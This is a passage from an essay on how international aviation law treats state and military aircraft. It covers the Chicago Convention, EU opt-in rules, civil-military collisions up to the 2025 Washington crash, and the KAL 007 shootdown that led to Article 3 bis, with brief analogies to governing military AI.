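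The United States opposed these objectives in *Determination of the Status of an Aircraft* (2015), its own paper for the committee. It cautioned against any attempt to regulate state aircraft through ICAO. It thought a consensus definition was very unlikely, and that guidance that would materially change what governments did was even less likely.

ICAO then asked its members what practical problems they had. Its *Examen d'autres points inscrits au Programme général des travaux du Comité juridique* (2018), a working paper in French, reports that 55 states replied and 47 raised no concern. Four wanted to amend Article 3, and three wanted ICAO to endorse an interpretation like the one its staff proposed in 1993. (The paper's figures add up to 56 states, so one of them must be slightly wrong.) The committee decided in 2018 that the old study was still relevant and dropped the subject from its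 work programme, according to ICAO's *Determination of the status of an aircraft*.

The survey suggests that the distinction between state and civil aircraft usually causes little trouble, though well over half of ICAO's members did not answer. Some governments may have been content because the vague wording let them classify their own flights as they chose, but the survey could not show how many.

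### Airliners built for the military

The use test also works for the many military aircraft based on airliners. Boeing developed the P-8, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, from the 737, and the KC-46, an aerial refueling tanker, from the 767. An airline and an air force can therefore operate very similar airframes.

For the KC-46, the FAA certified the basic aircraft as a version of the 767 and approved much of the added equipment as a modification of that design. The US Air Force had to approve the complete tanker, including military functions such as missile protection, for which civil regulators have no reason to set standards. The FAA's approval covers the design and does not make the tanker a civil aircraft. When the Air Force flies one on a military mission, it is responsible for the tanker's airworthiness and ICAO's standards do not apply.

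The arrangement gives an air force an airframe that a civil regulator has already examined, and the air force can benefit from spare parts and safety fixes developed for the airlines' fleets. It works because engineers can largely separate the airframe and engines, which do the same job in both versions, from the equipment installed for military missions.

### The European Union's exclusion and opt-in

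The European Union excludes more aircraft than the Chicago Convention does, but lets governments bring them back under its rules. Its basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, leaves out aircraft engaged in military, customs, police, search and rescue, firefighting, border control, coastguard or similar activities. The activity must be in the public interest, under a member state's control, and carried out by or for a public authority. A private company's aircraft can therefore be excluded when it fights fires for a government.

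The EU Regulation also classifies aircraft by use, but its list of excluded uses is longer than the one in Article 3. ICAO reads Article 3 as treating a firefighting aircraft as civil, which brings it under the Chicago Convention, while EU law leaves its regulation to national governments. The Regulation classifies airports by who runs them, and excludes those "controlled and operated by the military", according to EASA's *Article 1* (2018), the European agency's online edition of the Regulation. According to the preamble, published by EUR-Lex, governments should make sure that military airports open to the public are as safe as the civil requirements would make them.

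The Regulation also has a due regard clause, which is broader than the one in the Chicago Convention because it covers flying as well as rule-writing. Governments must ensure that the excluded activities take place with due regard to the Regulation's safety objectives and, where appropriate, keep the aircraft safely separated from others. Each government still decides what this means for its own air force.

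A member state may opt in by applying whole sections of the Regulation, such as those on airworthiness or air operations, to some or all of its excluded activities. It may do so only if it considers that the rules can work effectively for those activities. From the date it chooses, those sections replace national law on the matters they cover, according to EASA's *Opt-In Article 2(6)*.

The incentive to opt in is partly commercial. EASA's *What is the opt-in for state operations/ aircraft?* explains that aircraft in the European system benefit from mutual recognition of certificates, move more freely within the Union and gain market value. A government planning to sell its old helicopters to private buyers, for instance, would have a reason to keep them certified under the civil rules. The Regulation's preamble also cites safety, efficiency and the ability to work with civil systems.

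Poland has applied the EU rules to firefighting since March 2019, according to EASA's *List of Active Article 2(6) of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2025). Governments can also opt out later. The Netherlands had applied the rules to its coastguard and search and rescue flights, but withdrew those flights from the section on air operations in February 2025, when its national regulation for those aircraft took effect. The Dutch seem to have used the EU rules until they had written their own.

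## After 1947: military and civil aircraft in the same airspace

Aircraft in military service are exempt from ICAO's standards but share airspace with airliners. The due regard clause in Article 3(d) of the Chicago Convention therefore requires governments to consider the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their state aircraft. Each government decides what that requires, and how much freedom it has depends partly on where its aircraft are flying.

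### National airspace and the high seas

Article 12 requires every member to ensure that aircraft flying over its territory follow its rules of the air, which cover matters such as altitude, right of way and obedience to air traffic controllers. Members must keep those rules as close to ICAO's as possible. Each government also commands its own air force, so it can put fighters and airliners under one controller, keep them in separate areas, or exempt the fighters from a rule that applies to all other aircraft.

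No state has sovereignty over the airspace above the high seas. Article 12 makes ICAO's rules apply there, and members cannot file differences from them. But these rules bind only civil aircraft, because Article 3(a) excludes state aircraft. ICAO has divided the airspace over the oceans into flight information regions and allocated each to a state, whose controllers manage civil traffic. A foreign bomber may cross such a region without filing a flight plan or speaking to the controllers.

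The 1982 law of the sea convention goes a little further than Article 3(d), which covers only the writing of regulations. State aircraft passing through international straits must fly with due regard for the safety of navigation at all times, and should normally comply with ICAO's safety measures. On the high seas, states must have due regard for each other's interests.

ICAO's Assembly has also asked governments to ensure that their state aircraft over the high seas do not endanger civil traffic and that they follow ICAO's rules of the air as far as practicable. Members have no legal duty to comply, and each air force decides what is practicable.

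### The American instruction to military pilots

*Use of International Airspace by U.S. Military Aircraft* (2015), a Department of Defense instruction to all US armed forces, sets out the American interpretation of due regard. US military aircraft must follow ICAO's flight procedures in international airspace when this is "practical and compatible with the mission". Routine flights between bases would normally have to follow them. The instruction lists several kinds of flight that might not, including classified or politically sensitive missions, military contingencies, aircraft carrier operations and some training.

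On those flights the aircraft's commander must meet at least one of five conditions:

- The aircraft flies in weather clear enough for the crew to see other traffic.
- It flies in poorer visibility for no longer than necessary, and the commander judges the risk to other aircraft acceptable.
- A ship, aircraft or ground station watches the surrounding airspace continuously and stays in contact with the commander.
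- A manned aircraft carries radar good enough to keep it clear of others.
- An unmanned aircraft carries a system that its own service has certified for the purpose.

A senior civilian official in the department must approve any other method. Commanders may suspend these procedures in war, a national emergency or similar circumstances, but must still minimise the danger to non-hostile aircraft and ships.

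Crews flying with due regard in this sense take over responsibility from the controllers for keeping clear of other aircraft. A paper for a 2015 ICAO symposium (ICAO, 2015) advised settling the status of such a flight before it leaves the controllers' radio frequency. The controllers then at least know that an aircraft they are no longer directing is nearby.

The department says its procedures fulfil the United States' obligations under international law, and no outside body has reviewed that claim. The conditions are reasonably specific, and a pilot who ignored them would presumably answer to a superior officer. But only Americans judge whether the United States has shown due regard, and often the judge is the commander of the aircraft concerned. A due regard clause in an AI treaty would have the same weakness unless it named someone else to judge compliance.

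### Disagreements between governments

Maluf-Mas's article in the *American University International Law Review* describes two incidents in which the United States and a rival disagreed about what due regard required. In April 2001 an American reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The United States said the fighter had flown dangerously close and ignored recognised interception procedures. China objected to the flight itself, because the Americans were gathering intelligence within 200 nautical miles of its coast.

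In March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed into the water. The United States complained of unsafe manoeuvres. Russia replied that the drone had been flying with its transponder off in an area that Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine. A transponder reports an aircraft's identity and altitude in reply to signals from radar stations and other aircraft.

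Neither incident involved an airliner, so they are weak evidence about civil safety. But they show that "due regard" does not settle whether a military crew must keep its transponder on, or what distance it must keep. Maluf-Mas wants ICAO to set requirements on transponders, contact with controllers and minimum distances. The parties are far apart. Some countries require foreign aircraft to identify themselves in air defence zones that extend over the high seas, while the American instruction forbids crews that are only passing through such a zone from complying with requirements beyond ICAO's flight procedures.

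### Warning airliners about missiles and exercises

ICAO has had more success with rules on military activities near civil traffic than with rules on military aircraft themselves. Since March 1981, Annex 11 has required governments to coordinate any activity that might endanger civil aircraft, such as firing missiles or launching rockets, with the air traffic services concerned, early enough for the authorities to warn pilots. The aim is to avoid danger and minimize disruption. ICAO also has a manual on such military activities, which explains how armed forces and air traffic services should agree on the place, the time and the airspace to close. ICAO wants armed forces to consult controllers first, instead of just announcing that they are about to fire.

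ICAO can do little when a government ignores the rule. *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (Huang 2009), a doctoral thesis by an ICAO lawyer, describes ICAO's response to North Korea's missile launches. On 31 August 1998, part of a North Korean rocket fell into the Pacific off north-eastern Japan, near an airway in a route system that carried about 180 flights a day between Asia and North America. The ICAO Assembly urged all members to comply strictly with the Convention and its annexes.

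North Korea fired several more missiles on 5 July 2006. The president of ICAO's Council wrote the next day to ask how North Korea had met the requirements of Annex 11. The reply enclosed a foreign ministry statement that it would be "quite foolish" to give the United States and Japan advance notice. The president wrote again on 11 July, and Huang found no further answer in ICAO's records.

North Korea was bound by the standard because it had not filed a difference from it. Huang thinks it would have had to give warning even if it had filed one. He relies on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must warn shipping of a minefield in its own waters. If a state owes that warning in its own territory, he argues, it must owe at least as much on the high seas, which belong to no state. The argument is persuasive, but a legal duty to warn would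 not have protected an airliner that crossed the missiles' path in 2006.

The rules on sharing airspace from day to day are weaker. Huang points out that under the Assembly's 2007 resolution, members only "should as necessary" start or improve coordination between their civil and military air traffic services. The European Union made such coordination compulsory in a 2005 regulation on the flexible use of airspace. Governments there set up areas of airspace in national policy, allocate them each day according to users' needs, and can release or reassign them at short notice. They no longer treat any area as permanently civil or military. Civil and military controllers must be able to contact each other directly to deal with particular aircraft.

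### The 1985 dispute over ICAO's authority

Huang traces ICAO's caution to an argument about whether the organization may deal with military aircraft at all. In 1985 the Council considered a standard on intercepting civil aircraft, which required governments' interception rules to comply with the Convention, particularly its due regard clause. Military aircraft carry out most interceptions. The American representative said the standard would be beyond ICAO's legal authority and therefore have no effect, because Article 3 excludes state aircraft. Several other governments, including the Soviet Union, agreed.

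ICAO's Legal Bureau answered that the standard was meant to protect civil aviation, which was ICAO's responsibility even where this affected the operation of state aircraft. In its view, Article 3(d) gave the Council no power to legislate but did not stop it from adopting standards on the safety of civil aircraft during interceptions. The majority of the Council adopted the standard. The United States did not file a difference, probably because it regarded the standard as void. Huang notes that no one could rule on the objection, since the Council could not judge its own powers and the Assembly had no authority over standards.

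Under the Legal Bureau's reasoning, a civil agency can regulate the danger that armed forces pose to civilians without claiming authority over military equipment in general. Governments have sometimes accepted such rules. A treaty concluded under ICAO's auspices on marking plastic explosives, so that detectors can find them, also covers explosives made for armed forces, and it had 138 parties by July 2008. The collisions and near misses since 1971 give some idea of what such rules might have to cover.

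### Shizukuishi, 1971

On 30 July 1971 a Japanese air force F-86 fighter collided near Shizukuishi, in northern Japan, with an All Nippon Airways Boeing 727 flying from Sapporo to Tokyo. All 162 people on the airliner died. The fighter's pilot, a trainee, parachuted to safety.

The trainee was practising formation flying with an instructor in a second fighter when the two aircraft strayed into the airway that the Boeing was using. A pilot in formation has to watch the leader closely, so the trainee was badly placed to look out for an airliner, and the instructor's warning came too late. The airliner's crew had no equipment to warn them of the fighter.

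The head of Japan's Defense Agency resigned, and the courts convicted the instructor of negligence but acquitted the trainee. The government moved military training areas away from the airways, and in 1975 parliament tightened the aviation law's restrictions on training flights in busy airspace. Japan needed no treaty for any of this, because the collision happened over its own territory and both aircraft were subject to its laws.

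### Nantes, 1973

French civil air traffic controllers were on strike in early 1973, and the government had brought in military controllers to replace them. On 5 March two Spanish airliners bound for London, an Iberia DC-9 from Palma de Mallorca and a Convair 990 of the charter airline Spantax from Madrid, were approaching Nantes at the same altitude.

The controllers planned to separate the two aircraft by time, and told the crew of the Spantax Convair to reach Nantes later. The Convair was too close to lose enough time by slowing down, so the crew wanted to fly a full circle. They had trouble reaching the controllers by radio and began the turn without a clearance. The Convair struck the DC-9 in cloud. All 68 people on the DC-9 died. The Convair lost part of a wing but landed safely at a military airfield.

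Unlike at Shizukuishi, both aircraft were civil. Article 3 excludes military aircraft but not military controllers, so France had the same duties towards the two airliners whoever was in the control room. The failure seems to have come from an emergency system whose staff were less used to the traffic and had poor communications. Several foreign airlines avoided French airspace after the collision, and the civil controllers returned when the strike ended. It is hard to identify a lasting international rule that came out of the collision.

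### Flights without transponders over the Baltic, 2014

On 3 March 2014, shortly after leaving Copenhagen for Rome, a Scandinavian Airlines Boeing 737 with 132 passengers came close to a Russian reconnaissance aircraft south-east of Malmö. The Russian crew had not switched on a transponder. Good visibility and an alert airline crew reportedly prevented a collision. In December Swedish officials reported a second encounter in the same area, involving a flight from Copenhagen to Poland. Russia said its aircraft had stayed more than 70 kilometres from the airliner.

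When a pilot switches off an aircraft's transponder, civil controllers may not see the aircraft, because most civil air traffic control depends on radar that interrogates transponders. Airliners' collision warning systems use the same signals, so they cannot detect it. Airline pilots can then rely only on their eyes, unless a military radar operator notices the danger and tells the civil controllers.

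Nobody died in the Baltic encounters, and they led to only modest changes. At the European Commission's request, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency studied the problem and recommended closer civil-military coordination and more consistent national practices on due regard. ICAO's regional office brought the Baltic states together to write recommended practices for military flights over the sea. None of this obliged foreign air forces to use transponders. Russia was not alone in flying without them, since NATO members also flew reconnaissance aircraft that way.

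### Washington, 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet arriving from Wichita, collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died, the highest death toll in a US aviation accident since November 2001. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal accident investigator, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that both the FAA and the Army had contributed through systemic failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management.

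Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), the board chair's testimony to Congress, gives the full analysis. The helicopter was on an annual check flight for a pilot using night-vision goggles, following a published helicopter route down the river. The tower had asked the jet to land on a different runway, whose approach crossed the route. A helicopter above the eastern bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

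One controller was directing both helicopters and airliners, with up to twelve aircraft on his frequencies. He told the helicopter crew about the jet two minutes before the collision and asked about it again twenty seconds before. Each time, the instructor replied that the crew had it in sight and offered to stay clear by eye. Because of poor reception, the crew did not hear the word "circling", which would have told them the jet was changing runways. They also missed an instruction to pass behind it, because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button at that moment. The investigators concluded that the crew never realised a collision was coming.

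Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar recorded 348 occasions on which a helicopter on one of two river routes came within 500 feet of an airplane. Controllers at Reagan National Airport had proposed moving or abolishing the route after a near miss in 2013, but the FAA did not act. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The FAA closed that stretch of the route in March 2025.

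The Army also contributed by not collecting flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know that its crews routinely flew above the route's maximum height. No one in the brigade had reported a near miss between aircraft around Washington. Homendy called the lack of monitoring "an unacceptable oversight" given the density of civil traffic, and found that the Army's safety process did not meet its own department's requirements. The American armed forces had rules that gave civil aircraft some protection, but nobody outside the department made sure that the Army followed them.

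### Position broadcasting and the military exemption

Much of the public argument since has been about ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). With ADS-B Out, an aircraft broadcasts its position, usually from satellite navigation, to controllers and anyone else with a receiver. With ADS-B In, a crew can see other aircraft's broadcast positions on a cockpit display. Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out around the busiest American airports and above 10,000 feet, but it does not require ADS-B In.

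Federal regulations exempt military aircraft on sensitive government missions from broadcasting. The helicopter's crew were only training, but the Army considered the flight sensitive because of its routes and landing sites. The helicopter was therefore not required to broadcast and did not do so.

Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash*, attributes the missing broadcast to security concerns, but Homendy's testimony also describes incorrect transponder settings. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched the transponder to the mode that should have started the broadcast, apparently because they were approaching busy airspace. This broke an Army rule against changing modes in flight. The helicopter still did not broadcast, because the broadcast function was off and another setting was wrong. Those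 settings had probably been wrong since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023, and inspectors found similar errors on other helicopters of the same battalion. The exemption made it lawful to fly without broadcasting, but the helicopter probably would not have broadcast even if the exemption had not existed.

The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Radar was already tracking the helicopter, so the controller's warning would have come at about the same time with a broadcast, and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive one. The jet's collision warning system detected the helicopter and announced "Traffic, traffic" about twenty seconds before the impact. It did not instruct the pilots to climb or descend because its designers had suppressed those instructions close to the ground, where false alarms are common.

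ADS-B In would have made a larger difference. In the NTSB's simulation, it alerted the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before the collision and gave the helicopter's direction and distance. The helicopter crew's tablets could have shown the jet 48 seconds before the collision, but the crew were probably not looking at them while flying low at night, and could not have heard an alert over the noise. The investigators noted that such technology works best when every aircraft broadcasts all the time, so the exemption may matter more in a future accident than it did in this one.

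Among its 50 recommendations, the NTSB asked the armed forces to check their transponders every year, let crews turn on ADS-B Out in flight, and fit ADS-B In to all military aircraft that use airspace where ADS-B Out is required. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, so the matter went to Congress.

### Congress and the Pentagon

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would have required wider use of ADS-B by civil and military aircraft and narrowed the military's freedom to fly without it. The Pentagon supported the bill, then withdrew its support shortly before the House voted in February 2026, citing cost and "operational security risks". The House voted 264 to 133 in favor, according to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*, but the bill fell one vote short because House leaders had used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

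In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. It would require military aircraft to carry collision prevention technology by 2031, except for fighters, bombers, drones and other special mission aircraft, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The NTSB had criticised an earlier version, but said the amended bill would address its recommendations once the agencies had carried it out. The victims' families objected that the technology the bill relied on was not ready for installation and that Congress would be pressed to grant delays.

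On 17 November 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced a compromise that would require airliners and other civil aircraft to carry ADS-B In. The provisions on military aircraft were still under negotiation the next day, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, expected Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year. Senator Maria Cantwell, who announced the deal with him, said that military aircraft in shared airspace "must meet the same standards as everyone else", as Funk reported. Until a bill becomes law, the general exemption for sensitive missions appears to remain in force.

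Congress has authority over both the FAA and the armed forces, and it had a recent disaster, a detailed investigation and near-unanimous votes in favour of reform. Even so, it settled the civil side of the problem first. An international agency that tried to set safety rules for military aircraft, or for military AI, would have to persuade many governments without authority over any of their armed forces.

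### Curaçao, December 2025

On 12 December 2025 the crew of a JetBlue airliner flying from Curaçao to New York stopped their climb to avoid a US Air Force tanker. The pilot told controllers that the tanker had crossed the airliner's path at the same altitude with its transponder off. The US military was then building up its forces around Venezuela. No one was hurt, and the US military command for the region said it was looking into the incident. It is unclear whether any procedure changed as a result.

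The tanker's crew may have complied with the 2015 instruction, even if the JetBlue pilot's account is correct. The instruction treats clear weather as sufficient if the crew keep a lookout, and does not list a working transponder among its five conditions. Research that the NTSB cited on the Washington collision suggests that keeping a lookout is a weak safeguard. In flight tests, most pilots who had no warning first saw the other aircraft when it was one to two nautical miles away. Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots each cover that distance in four to eight seconds. Pilots have more time when the paths cross at an angle, but an aircraft on a collision course is hard to notice because it hardly moves in the pilot's field of view.

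### Would a treaty covering state aircraft have done better?

The causes of the three collisions are well documented. The evidence on the near misses is thinner because it consists largely of accounts from crews and governments, and in the Baltic those accounts conflict. Even complete evidence on all five cases could not show how much harm the exclusion of state aircraft has caused. That would require a comparison with a treaty that put military aircraft under common safety standards, and there has never been one. The Paris Convention treated military aircraft separately, and the Havana Convention did not cover them.

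The cases suggest that wider coverage would have mattered more in some places than others. Japan already had full authority over both aircraft in the Shizukuishi collision, as did the United States in the Washington collision. At Nantes the aircraft were civil and ICAO's standards already applied. The FAA, which laid out the Washington helicopter route, is a civil regulator whose oversight ICAO audits. An international standard for military aircraft might have prompted the Army to monitor its flights, but the American armed forces had ignored a similar requirement of their own.

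A treaty could have changed the law more in the Baltic and Curaçao cases. If it had required military aircraft to keep their transponders on over the high seas, both flights would have been breaches. Under the present rules, each government could claim that it had shown due regard. The crews would probably not have obeyed a transponder rule, since reconnaissance aircraft often fly without transponders to be harder to find. A government could also have declared a national emergency under Article 89.

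Collisions and near misses are also a biased sample, because they leave out the military aircraft that cross civil airways every day without incident, usually under the same controllers as the airliners. Without a count of those flights, nobody can calculate how much riskier state aircraft are than civil ones in the same airspace. The European Union, where coordination is compulsory, can be partly compared with countries that only follow ICAO's recommendation, but European countries also have denser radar coverage and better-funded regulators than many others, which could explain any difference in safety.

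## 1983 and 1984: the shooting down of KAL 007 and the adoption of Article 3 bis

Besides the accidental collisions and near misses between military aircraft and airliners, governments have fired on airliners deliberately, usually after one strayed into airspace they controlled. The Chicago Convention originally had no provision on this. Its members adopted one, Article 3 bis, in May 1984, eight months after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 (KAL 007) with 269 people on board.

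### Three earlier shootings

On 27 July 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down an El Al airliner that had strayed into Bulgarian airspace on its way to Tel Aviv, killing all 58 people on board. Israel sued Bulgaria in the International Court of Justice, but the Court decided in 1959 that it had no jurisdiction. The United Nations General Assembly called on all states to take the measures needed to avoid such incidents, and ICAO's staff began to study the law.

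The staff reported in 1956 that governments disagreed about whether international law allowed them to shoot down an unarmed civil aircraft. Some thought the law forbade it in any circumstances, while others denied that any such rule existed. According to Huang, several countries had laws under which their forces would shoot down or might fire on an aircraft that lacked clearance, left its corridor or entered a prohibited area, in some cases without warning.

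On 21 February 1973 Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan Arab Airlines Boeing 727 over the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel then occupied. Between 106 and 110 people died, depending on the source. Israel called the shooting an error and promised compensation without accepting liability. ICAO's Assembly condemned Israel by name before directing the Council to investigate, and Israel's observer later complained, "The judge passed sentence and then proceeded to hear witnesses."

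In April 1978 a Soviet fighter fired on Korean Air Lines flight 902, a Boeing 707 that had strayed over the Kola Peninsula on its way from Paris to Seoul. Two passengers died, and the captain landed on a frozen lake.

None of these shootings led to an amendment of the Chicago Convention. Governments found it easier to condemn one another than to agree on a rule, since they could vote to condemn Israel without giving up their own power to fire on intruders.

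### How KAL 007 left its route

KAL 007 was a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul. After refuelling at Anchorage, Alaska, it left at 13:00 UTC on 31 August 1983 with 240 passengers and 29 airline staff, according to the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* in ICAO's 1993 report. Its planned route towards Japan passed close to Soviet airspace off the Kamchatka Peninsula.

In heading mode, the 747's autopilot held a fixed compass direction. In inertial navigation mode, it followed a route the crew had programmed, but it locked on to that route only if the aircraft was within 7.5 nautical miles of it. If the crew switched to this mode when the aircraft was further away, the autopilot kept to the old heading.

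ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot switch in heading mode or turned it too late. The flight recorder showed a constant magnetic heading from soon after take-off until the attack, held too accurately for anything but the autopilot to have been flying. The aircraft was about 12 nautical miles north of its route at Bethel in western Alaska, and about 160 nautical miles off it by the last waypoint before Kamchatka.

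The crew could have noticed the deviation at any time in those five hours. KAL 007 drifted out of range of the short-range radio it would normally have used, and its crew had to ask another Korean airliner to relay some of their position reports. ICAO found that the crew did not follow proper navigation procedures, though the cockpit displays may also not have shown clearly which mode was active. Military radar in Alaska recorded the aircraft off its route, but according to the American representatives, nobody there noticed at the time.

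### The interception

An American RC-135, a four-engine reconnaissance aircraft, was flying north-east of Kamchatka that night. When KAL 007 approached the peninsula from the same direction, Soviet air defence staff assumed it was the RC-135. Fighters tried and failed to intercept it between about 16:40 and 17:08 UTC. The airliner crossed Kamchatka and flew on over the Sea of Okhotsk towards Sakhalin Island.

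ICAO reconstructed what happened next from Soviet recordings. Radar staff on Sakhalin marked the track as one military aircraft. At 17:53 the command declared it a combat target, to be destroyed if it crossed the border. At 18:08 the pilot of the leading fighter, a Su-15, reported that he could see the aircraft from 4.5 to 5 kilometres away but could not identify its type in the dark. Someone suggested that four contrails would mean an RC-135. A Boeing 747 also has four engines, so counting contrails could not tell the two apart.

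An order to destroy the aircraft came at 18:09, while it was still over the high seas, but the command immediately changed this to an order to wait until the aircraft crossed the border. Shortly after 18:12 the fighter queried the airliner with the Soviet electronic identification system and got no reply, which proved little because a Korean airliner presumably lacked the equipment to answer.

By 18:16 KAL 007 was back in Soviet airspace. A minute later an air defence officer mentioned that it might be a passenger aircraft. After confusion about whether it was showing lights, the command confirmed the order to destroy it, commenting "If there are no lights it cannot be a passenger". The people giving the orders thus knew of the doubts about its identity and settled them with a weak inference.

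The pilot reported flashing his lights at 18:19 and firing a burst from his cannon at 18:21. He told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1991 that he had been carrying armour-piercing shells, which do not glow like tracer, and that he doubted anyone could have seen them. Nobody tried to call the airliner on 121.5 megahertz, the international distress frequency. The cockpit recording contains casual conversation and no sign that the crew knew a fighter was nearby.

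At about 18:20 the airliner began to climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, a routine change that Tokyo's controllers had approved to save fuel. It slowed as it climbed, the fighter overshot, and the Soviet command took the climb for an evasive manoeuvre. By now the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace. The command repeated the order to destroy it, and the pilot dropped back and fired two missiles. At least one hit at 18:26:02, or 06:26 on 1 September, Sakhalin time. The crew kept limited control for a time, but the aircraft spiralled into the sea off the south-west coast of the island. All 269 people on board died. ICAO could not determine whether the airliner was inside Soviet airspace when the missile hit it.

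### Civil rules that nobody applied

ICAO found that the Soviet forces had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft and had not complied with ICAO's standards and recommended practices for intercepting civil aircraft. Soviet aviation publications already contained rules for such interceptions. According to a text in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, which appears to give the findings of a Russian commission, the air defence forces were convinced that the intruder was military because civil controllers had reported no civil aircraft in the area and the pilot could not recognise the type at night. They therefore followed the rules for military aircraft that violate the border instead.

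The Soviet forces therefore classified the aircraft before choosing which rules to apply, so even perfect civil rules would not have protected the passengers once the forces had misclassified it. A rule that applies only to civil aircraft protects passengers best if it also requires armed forces to treat an unidentified aircraft as civil until they know otherwise.

The pilot, Gennadiy Osipovich, complicated this account in his 1991 interviews. He said he had seen two rows of windows and known the aircraft was a civilian type, but that this meant nothing to him because such a plane could easily be converted for military use. He did not tell the ground controllers, and they did not ask. His recollection came eight years later and is hard to reconcile with the recordings, in which he reported that he could not identify the type.

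His reasoning is nevertheless close to the use test, and he was right that the windows did not settle the question. But his only evidence of what the aircraft was doing was its presence in Soviet airspace, and he was about to fire on it.

### The investigations of 1983 and 1993

ICAO's Council started its first investigation of the shooting down on 16 September 1983, and the investigators reported that December. They had no power to demand evidence. Without the flight recorders or the recordings of Soviet military communications, they relied heavily on simulations, with help from Boeing and the manufacturer of the navigation system. They concluded that the airliner had probably entered Soviet airspace by accident and set out several hypotheses about how.

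The Soviet government told the investigators that it had not found the recorders, although its divers had recovered them by late October. In memos that Russian President Boris Yeltsin released in 1992, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB advised the leadership to keep the recorders secret. They thought that either side could use the data to support its own account of the flight. They also noted that the recordings would confirm that the fighter had not called the airliner on the distress frequency.

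After Yeltsin's disclosures, ICAO decided in December 1992 to complete the investigation it had begun nine years earlier. Russia handed over the original tapes in January 1993, along with recordings of conversations between command centres and between fighter pilots and their controllers. These matched the other evidence, and the investigators found no sign of tampering.

The new evidence strengthened the first hypothesis of 1983, that the crew had inadvertently flown almost the whole way on one magnetic heading, and ruled out a major failure of the navigation equipment before the attack. It also gave investigators their first detailed record of the doubts in the Soviet command centres. Investigators still could not establish the fighter's position when it flashed its lights and fired its cannon, which matters for judging whether the airliner's crew could have seen either.

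The text that appears to come from the Russian commission differs from this result and suggests that the crew may have followed their actual route intentionally. That route ran within about 15 nautical miles of the great circle, the shortest path over the globe, from Anchorage to the Korean control region. The text also points out that the crew ignored several signs of trouble, such as missing beacon signals. But it says that there was no exhaustive evidence for this theory and that the commission could not explain why the crew would have chosen such a route. A wrong switch setting is a simpler explanation for the straight track and the relaxed conversation in the cockpit.

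UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), a telegram from the British delegation in Montreal, records that Russia, South Korea, Japan and the United States were all prepared to accept the report's sections on facts and analysis, but that Russia and South Korea each contested parts of the conclusions, for different reasons. At Britain's suggestion, the Council published the report without endorsing it, on the ground that it had asked only for the facts.

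The decade between the two reports shows how much a civil agency depends on armed forces for evidence of what they have done. ICAO learned what the Soviet commanders had said to one another only because the Soviet Union had collapsed and a new president wanted better relations with South Korea. An AI agency would face the same difficulty in investigating an incident in which an armed force had used a model, unless its treaty let it demand the records.

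### From the Security Council to Montreal

The Soviet Union at first said only that its fighters had intercepted an intruder, which had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September it admitted shooting the aircraft down, but maintained that KAL 007 had been spying. President Ronald Reagan called the shooting a "massacre", and his administration accused the Soviet Union of knowingly killing civilians. American intelligence soon learned from intercepted communications that the Soviet forces had believed they were firing at a spy plane, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*.

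The spying claim also mattered for ICAO's authority. If the airliner had been on a military intelligence mission, it could have counted as a state aircraft under the use test and so fallen outside the Chicago Convention. Neither investigation found evidence of such a mission.

On 12 September the Soviet Union vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution. No state has a veto in ICAO's Council, which decides most matters by majority. The Council met in an extraordinary session that week and ordered the first investigation, and the Assembly endorsed its decisions in October. On 6 March 1984, after the investigators had reported, the Council condemned "the use of armed force which resulted in the destruction of the Korean airliner". The Soviet Union was treated more mildly than Israel had been in 1973, when the Assembly condemned it by name before any investigation.

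The Assembly then held an extraordinary session to consider amending the Chicago Convention. On 10 May 1984 it adopted Article 3 bis unanimously, although the Cold War was at one of its tensest points.

According to Huang, each state undertook in an early draft of Article 3 bis to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft. The delegates changed this so that the members "recognize that every State must refrain" from doing so. The final wording treats the duty as one that already exists and also binds countries outside ICAO, rather than as a promise among the parties to the treaty.

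The delegates also argued about a proposal to refer directly to Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. France, the United States, the Soviet Union and Syria were among those that spoke, and some delegations argued that Article 51 had no bearing on the interception of civil aircraft. The Assembly settled on a general reference to rights and obligations under the Charter, though the debate made clear that this reference meant self-defence.

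Article 3 bis limits armed forces but also places new duties on civil aircraft and the governments responsible for them. This probably helped it win unanimous support, because governments worried about intruders got these duties in return for giving up the right to shoot at them.

### Article 3 bis, clause by clause

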